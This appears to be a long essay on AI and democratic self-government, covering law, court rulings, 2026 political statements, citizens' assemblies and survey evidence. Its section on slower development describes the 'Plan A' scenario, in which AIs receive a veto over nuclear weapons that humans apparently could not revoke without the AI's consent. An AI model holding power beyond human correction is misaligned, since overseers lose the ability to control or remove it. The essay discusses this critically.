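Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If they agreed to such a decision, they can still ask for a human to step in, give their own point of view and contest the result. Part of this article would still serve a purpose even if the AI were certain to be right, because a tenant might want a person to hear her. But legislatures can authorise fully automated decisions if they add safeguards, and the article covers only decisions about individuals.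 A tenant could invoke it if an AI adviser refused her a subsidy, but not to object that the adviser had written the whole housing code.

In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the score. One could also ask how strongly a council's votes draw on the adviser's drafts, though a court could hardly strike down a law because legislators had followed good advice.

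The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can also join, requires its members to take measures to keep AI from undermining the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions. They must also take measures to protect people's ability to join public debate and form their own opinions. An AI that replaced a parliament would end that parliament's independence, however good the AI's laws were. But members promise only measures that "seek to ensure" these protections, and it is unclear whether a parliament that willingly gave up its power would break the treaty.

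### Two German judgments

In March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it was unconstitutional to use the voting computers on which about two million Germans had voted in the 2005 federal election. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. Nobody had shown that the machines miscounted, and the court let the result stand. Even a machine that never erred would fail the court's test if ordinary voters couldn't check its count.

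The judges worried about hidden faults and fraud, so their rule is partly about error. But they gave the right to check to every citizen, not just to experts who might do the checking better. A similar standard for lawmaking would rule out an adviser whose reasons most people couldn't follow. The court ruled only on elections, though, and parliaments pass many laws that most citizens couldn't follow either.

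The court went further that June in reviewing the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the EU more powers. It held that the right to take part freely and equally in public authority is rooted in human dignity, and that an election loses its meaning if the elected body has too little left to decide. Germany's parliament therefore can't transfer so much power that Germans no longer govern themselves. Only the people could allow such a transfer, by adopting a new constitution, and the court left open whether some limits would bind even them.

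The reasoning in the Lisbon judgment doesn't depend on whether the EU governs badly. Of the rules discussed here, the judgment comes closest to protecting self-government for its own sake. The judges were thinking of a union of states run by people, but their argument seems to apply more strongly to an AI, since Germans at least elect members of the European Parliament.

### What leaders asked for in 2026

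Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. In a statement that day, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

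1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham was responding to a safety problem. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. If AI were certain to be safe, most of the compact would be unnecessary, but Burnham's statement that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" would still matter. In September, he had similarly wanted governments and not tech companies to take the biggest decisions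 over AI, according to Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). But a government with complete control of an AI could still tell it to write every law.

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and others on 30 October, gave a reason to keep decisions with people that doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. He warned that someone on a target list or in a border database may be "reduced to a mere data point" (as quoted in English in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). Even a perfectly accurate list could do that. The Pope began by saying that "certain decisions must never be delegated", but he then called for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. That is a weaker demand, since a person can oversee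 a decision that a machine makes.

Leo XIV also said people have a responsibility to guide AI, change it and, when necessary, reject its applications. The power to reject is closer to self-government than oversight is. He thought many of the right ethical principles were already known and that the most urgent need was for institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

Microsoft has drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct that requires its own models to stay under human control. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The code fits the plans of Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence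 at Microsoft* explains that he wants superintelligence to be subordinate to people.

An adviser that followed this code would let the council switch it off, provided it took its orders from the council and not from Microsoft, but the code wouldn't make the council read the adviser's next draft.

### A machine in the cabinet

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella the minister in charge of public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", since nobody could bribe or frighten Diella. An instrumentalist could accept that argument if it were true. Rama also remained responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human official above Diella could still change it.

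An actor named Bisha, whose image Diella uses, is suing the Albanian government and asking a court to suspend the AI "minister". According to Tirana Times, she says her contract covered only a digital assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal. The journalist Katerina Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money.

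By November 2026 Diella's work looked modest. It was helping people find services and fill in forms on the portal, where Rama said 19 services had become easier to use (Gazeta Telegraf, *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi*). It also presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message (24 Orë, *Më pak burokraci*). Rama now described it as a "servant" that takes on part of the work (Gazeta Telegraf, *Është parashikuar krijimi i një ministrie të dedikuar administratës publike dhe mirëqeverisjes*).

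These are the jobs of an assistant and a spokesperson. Councillors who sign whatever their adviser drafts hold office but don't make the decisions. Diella seems to be in much the same position, with people making the decisions behind it. So citizens learn little about who governs them from a machine's title. The title may even make this harder to find out, since an official who steered a contract to a friend could say that Diella chose the winner.

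### Citizens' assemblies

Reformers have proposed several ways to keep real decisions with people. Each protects some of the five human roles better than others.

| Proposal | Role it mainly protects | Who would hold that role |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly on the pace of AI | Setting the agenda | People drawn by lot |
| AI-assisted deliberation | Choosing among options | Whoever takes part |
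| Public drafting of AI's principles | Setting the agenda | The people invited to draft |
| Matters reserved to humans | Approving a proposal | Legislators or voters |
| Delegations that lapse | Removing the decider | The body that delegated |
| Slower development | None directly, but it gives people time to use all five | Governments that agree on the pace |

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants people drawn from across the world to help set the speed of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), which she wrote with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, compares AI companies to hunters in a story by Rousseau. If the hunters work together, they can catch a stag and all eat well, but if one runs off after a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter would rather have the stag and chases a hare only for fear that another hunter will.

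Suppose a company values a safe shared slowdown at 10, racing ahead at 6, and slowing down while a rival races at 0. It should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to keep to the agreed pace, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the company races. At 95% each, the chance is 77% and it slows down. A little more trust can therefore change what every company does. Landemore and Tang argue that this trust needs verification and a witness that all sides believe. Evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government, but an assembly independent of companies and governments might.

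The argument fails if a government values sole possession of superintelligence more than waiting together. At a value of 15, for example, it would race even if it were sure that everyone else would wait. The assembly's independence could also count against it in Washington and Beijing, the two capitals that matter most. If 1,000 members matched the world's population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese, and either government could dismiss the result as the opinion of foreigners.

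Assemblies have worked best when other institutions had to act on their conclusions. In Ireland, 99 citizens drawn by lot recommended changing the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban from the constitution in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy, but the government weakened many of them and no referendum followed. One Project's *How to Make AI* would let assemblies set binding goals and constraints for AI. That would prevent a repeat of the French result, but Lovett and Zuehl's objection to lotteries would apply, because nobody outside the assembly would have authored the constraints. The Irish method avoids that problem because the assembly set the agenda and everyone could vote on the change.

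Assemblies are too slow for emergencies, but *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that they could set in advance the limits within which officials may act quickly, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. For example, a city could allow its adviser in advance to close a burning street but forbid it to demolish a block.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

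AI might let many more people deliberate than fit in a hall. The best-known test is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, in small groups that discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The method had four steps:

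1. Each member of a group wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted many statements that the group might agree on.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick the best.
4. The members criticised the statement, the system revised it, and the members judged the result.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The revised statements also reflected minority criticisms, not just the majority's view. But the machine didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

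Habermas thought it essential that people argue with one another, but the groups that used the Habermas Machine didn't. Their members wrote to the machine and read its summary. The machine also wrote every statement they could choose from, so they might not notice a compromise that it left out.

Later proposals are much larger. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools could open up deliberation beyond the samples of tens or hundreds of people it has involved so far. Michiel Bakker, who helped create the Habermas Machine, has suggested that the best AI models could draft a global constitution for AI. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, turns this idea into a three-tier plan. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and what it should never do, and models would combine the answers into a draft within months. People would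 then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. National assemblies, referendums where possible, and finally a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace it.

The second tier has a small precedent. In 2022 Meta and researchers at Stanford brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. The first tier is riskier. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. Such models might hide the disagreements the consultation was meant to reveal. Landemore would report the results by region and add human deliberation as soon as time allowed. She also accepts that the final text would not be enforceable in court and would work more like the Universal Declaration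 of Human Rights, which many governments violate.

Critics have identified two other failures. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can produce a lot of participation without any influence, while Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to simulations that replace real citizens with algorithmic ones. As AI gets better at predicting what people would say, officials will find simulated citizens more tempting, since they cost less than real ones and are always available. Researchers who want AI to support deliberation face the same trade-off, which the introduction to the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes as a tension between making deliberation larger and keeping it authentic.

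### Public drafting of AI's principles

People could also shape an AI's decisions in advance by writing the principles its developer trains it on. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project consulted roughly 1,000 Americans, then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri reports in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the two sets of principles overlapped by about half, and that the public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well at language and reasoning.

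In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for its model Claude. Abiri complains that it doesn't mention the experiment and puts Anthropic's instructions above those of everyone else who uses Claude. He grants that the document is serious and transparent, and he doesn't suspect bad faith, but he argues that publishing a text doesn't make its writers accountable to the people it affects. His objection is to who wrote the principles, so it would remain even if every one of them were right.

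The experiment gives an instrumentalist a reason to ask the public too, since the publicly sourced model was less biased. But that reason would disappear if the company learned to write better principles by itself.

Public drafting could fail because principles are so general. A city might instruct its adviser to be impartial and still not know whether it would put families ahead of elderly tenants. The developer would also have to train the adviser on the principles, and could limit where they apply. Abiri notes that Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover some specialised models, and that the company said its military models wouldn't necessarily be trained on it. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council. Unlike a single round of drafting, a standing council could return to questions that its principles left open, but it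 would still need a way to make the company obey.

### Reserved matters and powers that expire

A simpler safeguard is a list of decisions that only humans may make. In March 2026 a coalition ranging from the conservative Steve Bannon to progressives, labour unions and faith groups endorsed 34 principles for AI, as AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported. The text, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, calls human control "non-negotiable" and says humans should choose what they delegate. Such a coalition can agree on that principle more easily than on which decisions belong on the list.

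The Lisbon judgment lists areas where a democracy especially needs room to decide for itself: criminal law, the use of force by police and soldiers, taxes and public spending, the welfare state, and culturally sensitive matters such as schools, family law and religion. The judges wrote the list with the EU in mind, but a parliament could also use it to choose which decisions to keep from AI. The list covers most of what people argue about at elections.

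Decisions left to an AI can still affect the ones reserved for people. Suppose a city reserves housing policy for its council and lets an AI adviser plan the buses. If the adviser moves three fast routes to the east side and rents there rise, the council has to write its housing code for a city that the bus plan has changed.

Delegations that expire unless renewed address a different danger, that nobody gets round to taking a power back. Since 1689 English law, and later British law, has forbidden a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament still has to pass a new act every five years, or the armed forces would lose their legal basis. A city could likewise give an AI adviser authority over parking rules for four years, after which the old rules would return unless the council voted otherwise.

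British governments have renewed the army without trouble for three centuries, which shows how easily renewal becomes routine. Renewal is also hard to refuse once people depend on the power. In the earlier example, a city starts with 40 planners and loses 10% of those remaining each year, so it would have 26 at the first four-year renewal, 17 at the second and 11 at the third. Since the city needs 12 to write a housing code, the council could safely refuse renewal at the first two votes but not at the third. An expiry date protects people's power to remove the adviser only if the date comes while they can still manage without the adviser.

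### Slower development

Most of these safeguards work better if people have time to build them. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI's abilities, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. Millions or billions of these AIs work on alignment under heavy guard. Once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, humans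 hand them the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". A president would still run the country from day to day, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them.

Plan A slows AI down and then ends in a partial handover. Humans would still set the agenda and choose policies, but the AI would hold a veto over the gravest matters, and humans apparently couldn't remove that veto without the AI's cooperation. Alexander's reason is that the remaining dangers, such as coups and nuclear war, come from badly motivated people. Someone who cares about authorship might accept this, since few people want a part in deciding to start a nuclear war. But whoever controls a country's most powerful weapons can usually control the rest of its government too, so human control over policy would depend on the AI's continued good will.

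The delay might not last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade, and better technology would eventually let people train one on ordinary university hardware. The plan therefore has to finish before the agreement breaks down, which puts pressure on people to hand over the sovereignty layer on time, whether or not they are ready. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement also doubted the politics, asking why a government that believed in superintelligence would let private companies control it.

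US Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause in advanced AI development. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he wrote that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future". A ban would spare councils from competing with a superhuman adviser, but it would also prevent whatever good that adviser would have done. Later voters could repeal the ban.

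Plan A would leave most of the world's people with little say over the delay or what follows it. Other countries would join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. The American and Chinese governments would agree to limit AI, and eventually to let AIs control the great powers' missiles, and Kenyans and Brazilians would have to live with both decisions.

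## What people prefer when offered better decisions by a machine

A poll could easily show whether the city's residents want to keep the housing decision, but learning why would be harder. A resident who objects to rule by the AI adviser may distrust the adviser, or may think the decision belongs to the residents however good the adviser is. Researchers can separate these motives only if they hold the results of a decision fixed, or find out whether people will accept worse results to decide for themselves. Economists tried both before the current dispute about AI.

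### What people pay to decide

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured what people give up to keep a decision. They paired participants and gave one member of each pair the right to choose a project that would earn money for both. Whoever chose the project also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort meant a better chance of success. The person holding the right then stated the minimum effort the partner would have to commit to in order to take over. At that minimum, keeping the choice and giving it up should be equally attractive.

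Later, the same people priced two lotteries with the same odds and prizes as those two options, but with nothing to decide. Someone who cared only about money would have priced both the same. On average, people priced the lottery that matched giving up the choice about 17% higher. At that rate, a person might keep a choice worth $10 until handing it over was worth $11.70, forgoing up to $1.70 for the right to decide.

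Distrust doesn't easily explain this, because the partner's effort was binding and people knew the odds. But each person had sole control of the decision, which also affected the partner's earnings, so some people may have been paying for power over someone else. A resident voting on a housing code is one of 100,000 and has almost no control over the result. The experiment can't show whether people would pay 17%, or anything, for a share in a joint decision.

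### Whether a rule works better when people chose it

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) ran an experiment in which a computer sometimes overruled a group's vote. They had 276 Brown University undergraduates play a game in groups of four, meeting one partner at a time. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who didn't got 40 each. A player who cheated a cooperative partner got 60 and left the partner with 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine players who cheated a cooperator. The fine would cut a cheater's 60 points to 48.

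The computer then chose at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it imposed or withheld the fine at random, and it told the players what had happened. Some groups therefore played under a fine they had chosen, and others under the same fine imposed by the computer. Dal Bó and colleagues compared only people who had voted the same way, because those who vote for a fine may be more cooperative to begin with. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round under the fine.

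| | The group's vote brought in the fine | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| People who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| People who voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Overall, the fine raised cooperation about 40% more when a vote brought it in than when the computer imposed it. Dal Bó and colleagues checked whether this was only because the vote showed that other players wanted to cooperate, and found that it wasn't. But the groups compared were small. The computer imposed the fine on only 33 people who had voted for it.

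An instrumentalist can welcome this result, because it shows that voting can make a rule work better, not that voting has any value beyond that. If landlords obeyed a code more willingly because the city had voted for it, the adviser's better code might do worse if it were imposed, but the adviser could solve that problem by asking for a vote. The benefit may also be limited to rules that depend on cooperation. *The Democracy Effect* confirmed the original finding with a new method of analysis, but found no such effect in an experiment where people did real work and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort.

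### Supposing that the AI decides better

Few studies of AI in government ask people to suppose that the AI would decide better. The clearest exception is a recent survey on AI and democracy by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, which questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

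Another pair of answers supports the same conclusion. Of those surveyed, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 89% of those who rated AI above their representatives still didn't want it to decide. Only 8.4% of respondents wanted another person to decide for them. The most popular answer, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues and leaves the decision to them.

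This fits a concern for authorship better than it fits mere distrust of machines. The same is true of one of the explanations respondents endorsed most widely, that people should decide because "we humans are the ones affected". At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it. It resembles Reiter's principle that laws should come from those who live under them, and it doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes.

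These answers should be read with caution. It is unclear what a more "accurate" law would be, so some respondents may have assumed that the AI was better at facts but no better at justice. People who chose an AI helper may have expected humans and AI together to get the best results. The participants were online volunteers, two-thirds of them under 35, and the Collective Intelligence Project says they don't represent any country's population. They also gave up nothing by answering "never", and some might have answered differently if the question had mentioned 300 extra families in shelters.

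People's stated views on handing over decisions may also differ from what they would allow. In the same survey, 30.6% were comfortable with an AI writing their arguments and 26.6% with an AI presenting them. A resident could want to keep making decisions herself and still have an AI present her views.

The polls mentioned earlier, in which most people rejected a world run by superintelligence or a carefree life as a pet, are harder to interpret. People may reject the first because they expect it to go badly. They may reject the second, despite its comfort, because being a pet sounds insulting, even if they have no view about who should write the housing code.

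### When the AI is as good or faster

Other researchers have told people that an AI would perform as well as officials or work more efficiently. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of the planned use of AI in Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit. Many participants said they would prefer a human case worker even if the AI were just as fast and accurate. Telling them they could appeal to a human raised their trust slightly but barely changed their overall judgment.

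These participants valued something besides speed and accuracy, but probably not authorship, since a claimant doesn't author the decision on her claim whether a case worker or a program makes it. She may want someone who will listen to her, or someone who can be blamed. A machine that only matches human performance is also a weaker test of people's preference for humans than one that beats it, because even someone with a slight preference has no reason to switch when the results are equal.

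*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of results from the effect of control. In a preregistered experiment in the United Kingdom, people read short descriptions of tax, welfare or bail decisions made either by humans or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that instead stressed that people couldn't understand the AI's decisions, challenge them or easily return to human administration sharply lowered both trust and perceived control.

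People can see that a government has improved and still feel that they have less control over it. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that early success with AI could therefore damage a government's legitimacy later. But people may notice a loss of control without minding it, and may even be glad of it, like someone who switches from driving to taking the train. Their experiment would be better evidence about the value of self-government if participants had also stated how much efficiency they would give up to regain control.

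### When humans keep the last word

People seem much less troubled by AI that recommends decisions than by AI that makes them. Lünich, Roth and Starke's *With AI through the energy crisis?* (2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. Some read about a citizens' council that proposed sites, and others about an AI that proposed them using data that included local opinion. In both versions, a public authority had to approve the sites. Respondents thought the council gave them slightly more influence, but there was no detectable difference in how fair they found the process, how well they expected it to work or how willingly they accepted the decision.

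Replacing a council of citizens with an AI hardly mattered to respondents as long as officials approved the result. This counts against the view that people want to write their own rules, though respondents may not have seen the council as their own, since few of them would ever sit on one.

Two of the same researchers had tested rule by AI alone in April 2019, with 572 members of a German survey panel. Participants read that the European Union's budget would be divided up by politicians, by an AI, or by politicians acting on an AI's suggestions. They rated the AI-only process as the least fair and thought it gave citizens the least influence. Although the AI was described as using all available data to get the best results, participants expected it to meet the budget's goals slightly less well than politicians would (3.15 against 3.37 on a five-point scale).

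That last result shows why authorship is hard to study with a questionnaire. Researchers can tell people that an AI gets the best results, but they can't make people believe it. Respondents who reject the AI may do so because they still think it would make mistakes.

In the three studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), British respondents also wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts, and to advise rather than decide. Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025), in *People’s preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, found in two studies that people want all three groups to share in decisions, so the British respondents weren't necessarily asking for citizens to rule alone. Someone who gives experts a large share presumably cares about results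 as well as having a say.

### Choosing an algorithm over a stranger

Some experiments seem to show the opposite, that people would rather have a machine decide. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had participants earn money through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, then paired them up and asked each whether a human or an algorithm should divide the pair's earnings. The human was a stranger with no stake in the outcome, and the algorithm had learned from other people's choices. More than 60% chose the algorithm, even when they had no reason to fear the human would be biased.

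However, the participants were slightly happier with human decisions, even after accounting for what was decided. If residents voted for the adviser but then liked its decisions a little less than the council's, it would be unclear whether their vote or their later reaction showed what they really preferred.

Chugunova and Luhan's participants could not divide the money themselves, so the study tested whom they would rather have decide for them. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) tested a similar choice and found that consumers often prefer an algorithm to a human when one of the two has to make a decision about them, mostly because of cost, speed and accuracy. A tenant might consistently choose an AI adviser over a clerk and still refuse to give up her vote on the housing code.

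*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) tests control directly against better outcomes in three experiments with 841 people. But the experiments concerned money and romance, where the person choosing bears most of the consequences. Answering the resident's question would take a study in which an AI has a proven record of making better rules for a group, the group can keep making its own, and its members know what they would lose by doing so. None of these studies combined all three features. Researchers could run such a test with small groups like those at Brown. If an AI's rules had earned earlier groups $30 each and their own rules $25, new groups could say how much of the $5 difference they would give up to vote on the rules themselves.

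### How stable these preferences are

Opinions about AI in government can change for reasons that have little to do with self-government. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 46% of Americans were confident in August 2026 that AI would act in the public interest, about the same share as in late 2024. But over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. A change in the quality of AI can't easily explain why the parties moved in opposite directions, so many people probably took their cue from politics, as the voters in Lenz's studies did.

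The order of questions also affects people's answers. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment on hiring discrimination with more than 11,000 Europeans. People who first thought about decisions by AI became more worried about bias in human recruiters, and people who first thought about biased recruiters became less worried about AI. A pollster could therefore make the council look better or worse by choosing whether to ask about the adviser first.

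Facts about AI seem to change people's views more than contact with it does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 workers got tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had barely changed their views about AI in public policy, but factual information about the technology did change opinions. *Democracy by algorithm?*, a study of attitudes to AI in the British and Japanese parliaments, found that people were more supportive if they saw AI as beneficial and less so if they feared it. Much of the current opposition may therefore rest on beliefs about what AI will do, and could shrink if AI kept doing well.

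### From what people want to what is valuable

Even if a careful study found that most people would accept somewhat worse laws in order to make the laws themselves, philosophers would disagree about what this showed. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. The usual reply is that people also desire things that aren't worth having, as majorities did when they wanted racial segregation, so a majority's desire for self-government doesn't make it valuable in itself.

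An instrumentalist might still have to count residents' preference for deciding themselves. If people's lives go better when they get what they want, then letting residents decide is one of the good results a council produces. But the council has this value only as long as residents want to decide, so an adviser that persuaded them to stop caring about the council would remove the reason to keep it. Lovett and Zuehl make the stronger claim that people under a perfect legislative algorithm would lack something valuable even if they didn't miss it.

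Surveys offer only indirect evidence on that claim, which depends heavily on readers sharing the sense that something is missing. The Collective Intelligence Project's results suggest that something like this sense is common among people who have never read the literature, not just among political philosophers. The sense could still be a bias. People often demand more money to give up a mug they own than they would pay to buy the same mug, and citizens may likewise value their votes more because they already have them. Researchers could test this by asking people who had lived under a good AI adviser for years whether they would pay to get a council, though the adviser might have shaped their answers.

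If most residents would vote to let the adviser take over, that also wouldn't show that they saw no value in governing themselves. A woman who sells her family home for twice its market price may still have loved it. It would be more informative to know what residents would demand in exchange. Residents who would hand over the housing code to an adviser no better than the council probably place little value on self-government. Those who would do it only to get every family out of the shelters may value self-government a great deal and still think that homes matter more. Whether such a vote could bind the people who cast it, or their children, is a separate question.

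A poll of the whole city would mostly record the views of people with secure homes, who would be little affected by a slightly worse housing code. A better poll would separately report the views of families in shelters, whom the worse code would harm most. If those families preferred the adviser's code and everyone else preferred to keep the vote, the result would show how much people value self-government when most of the harm falls on others.
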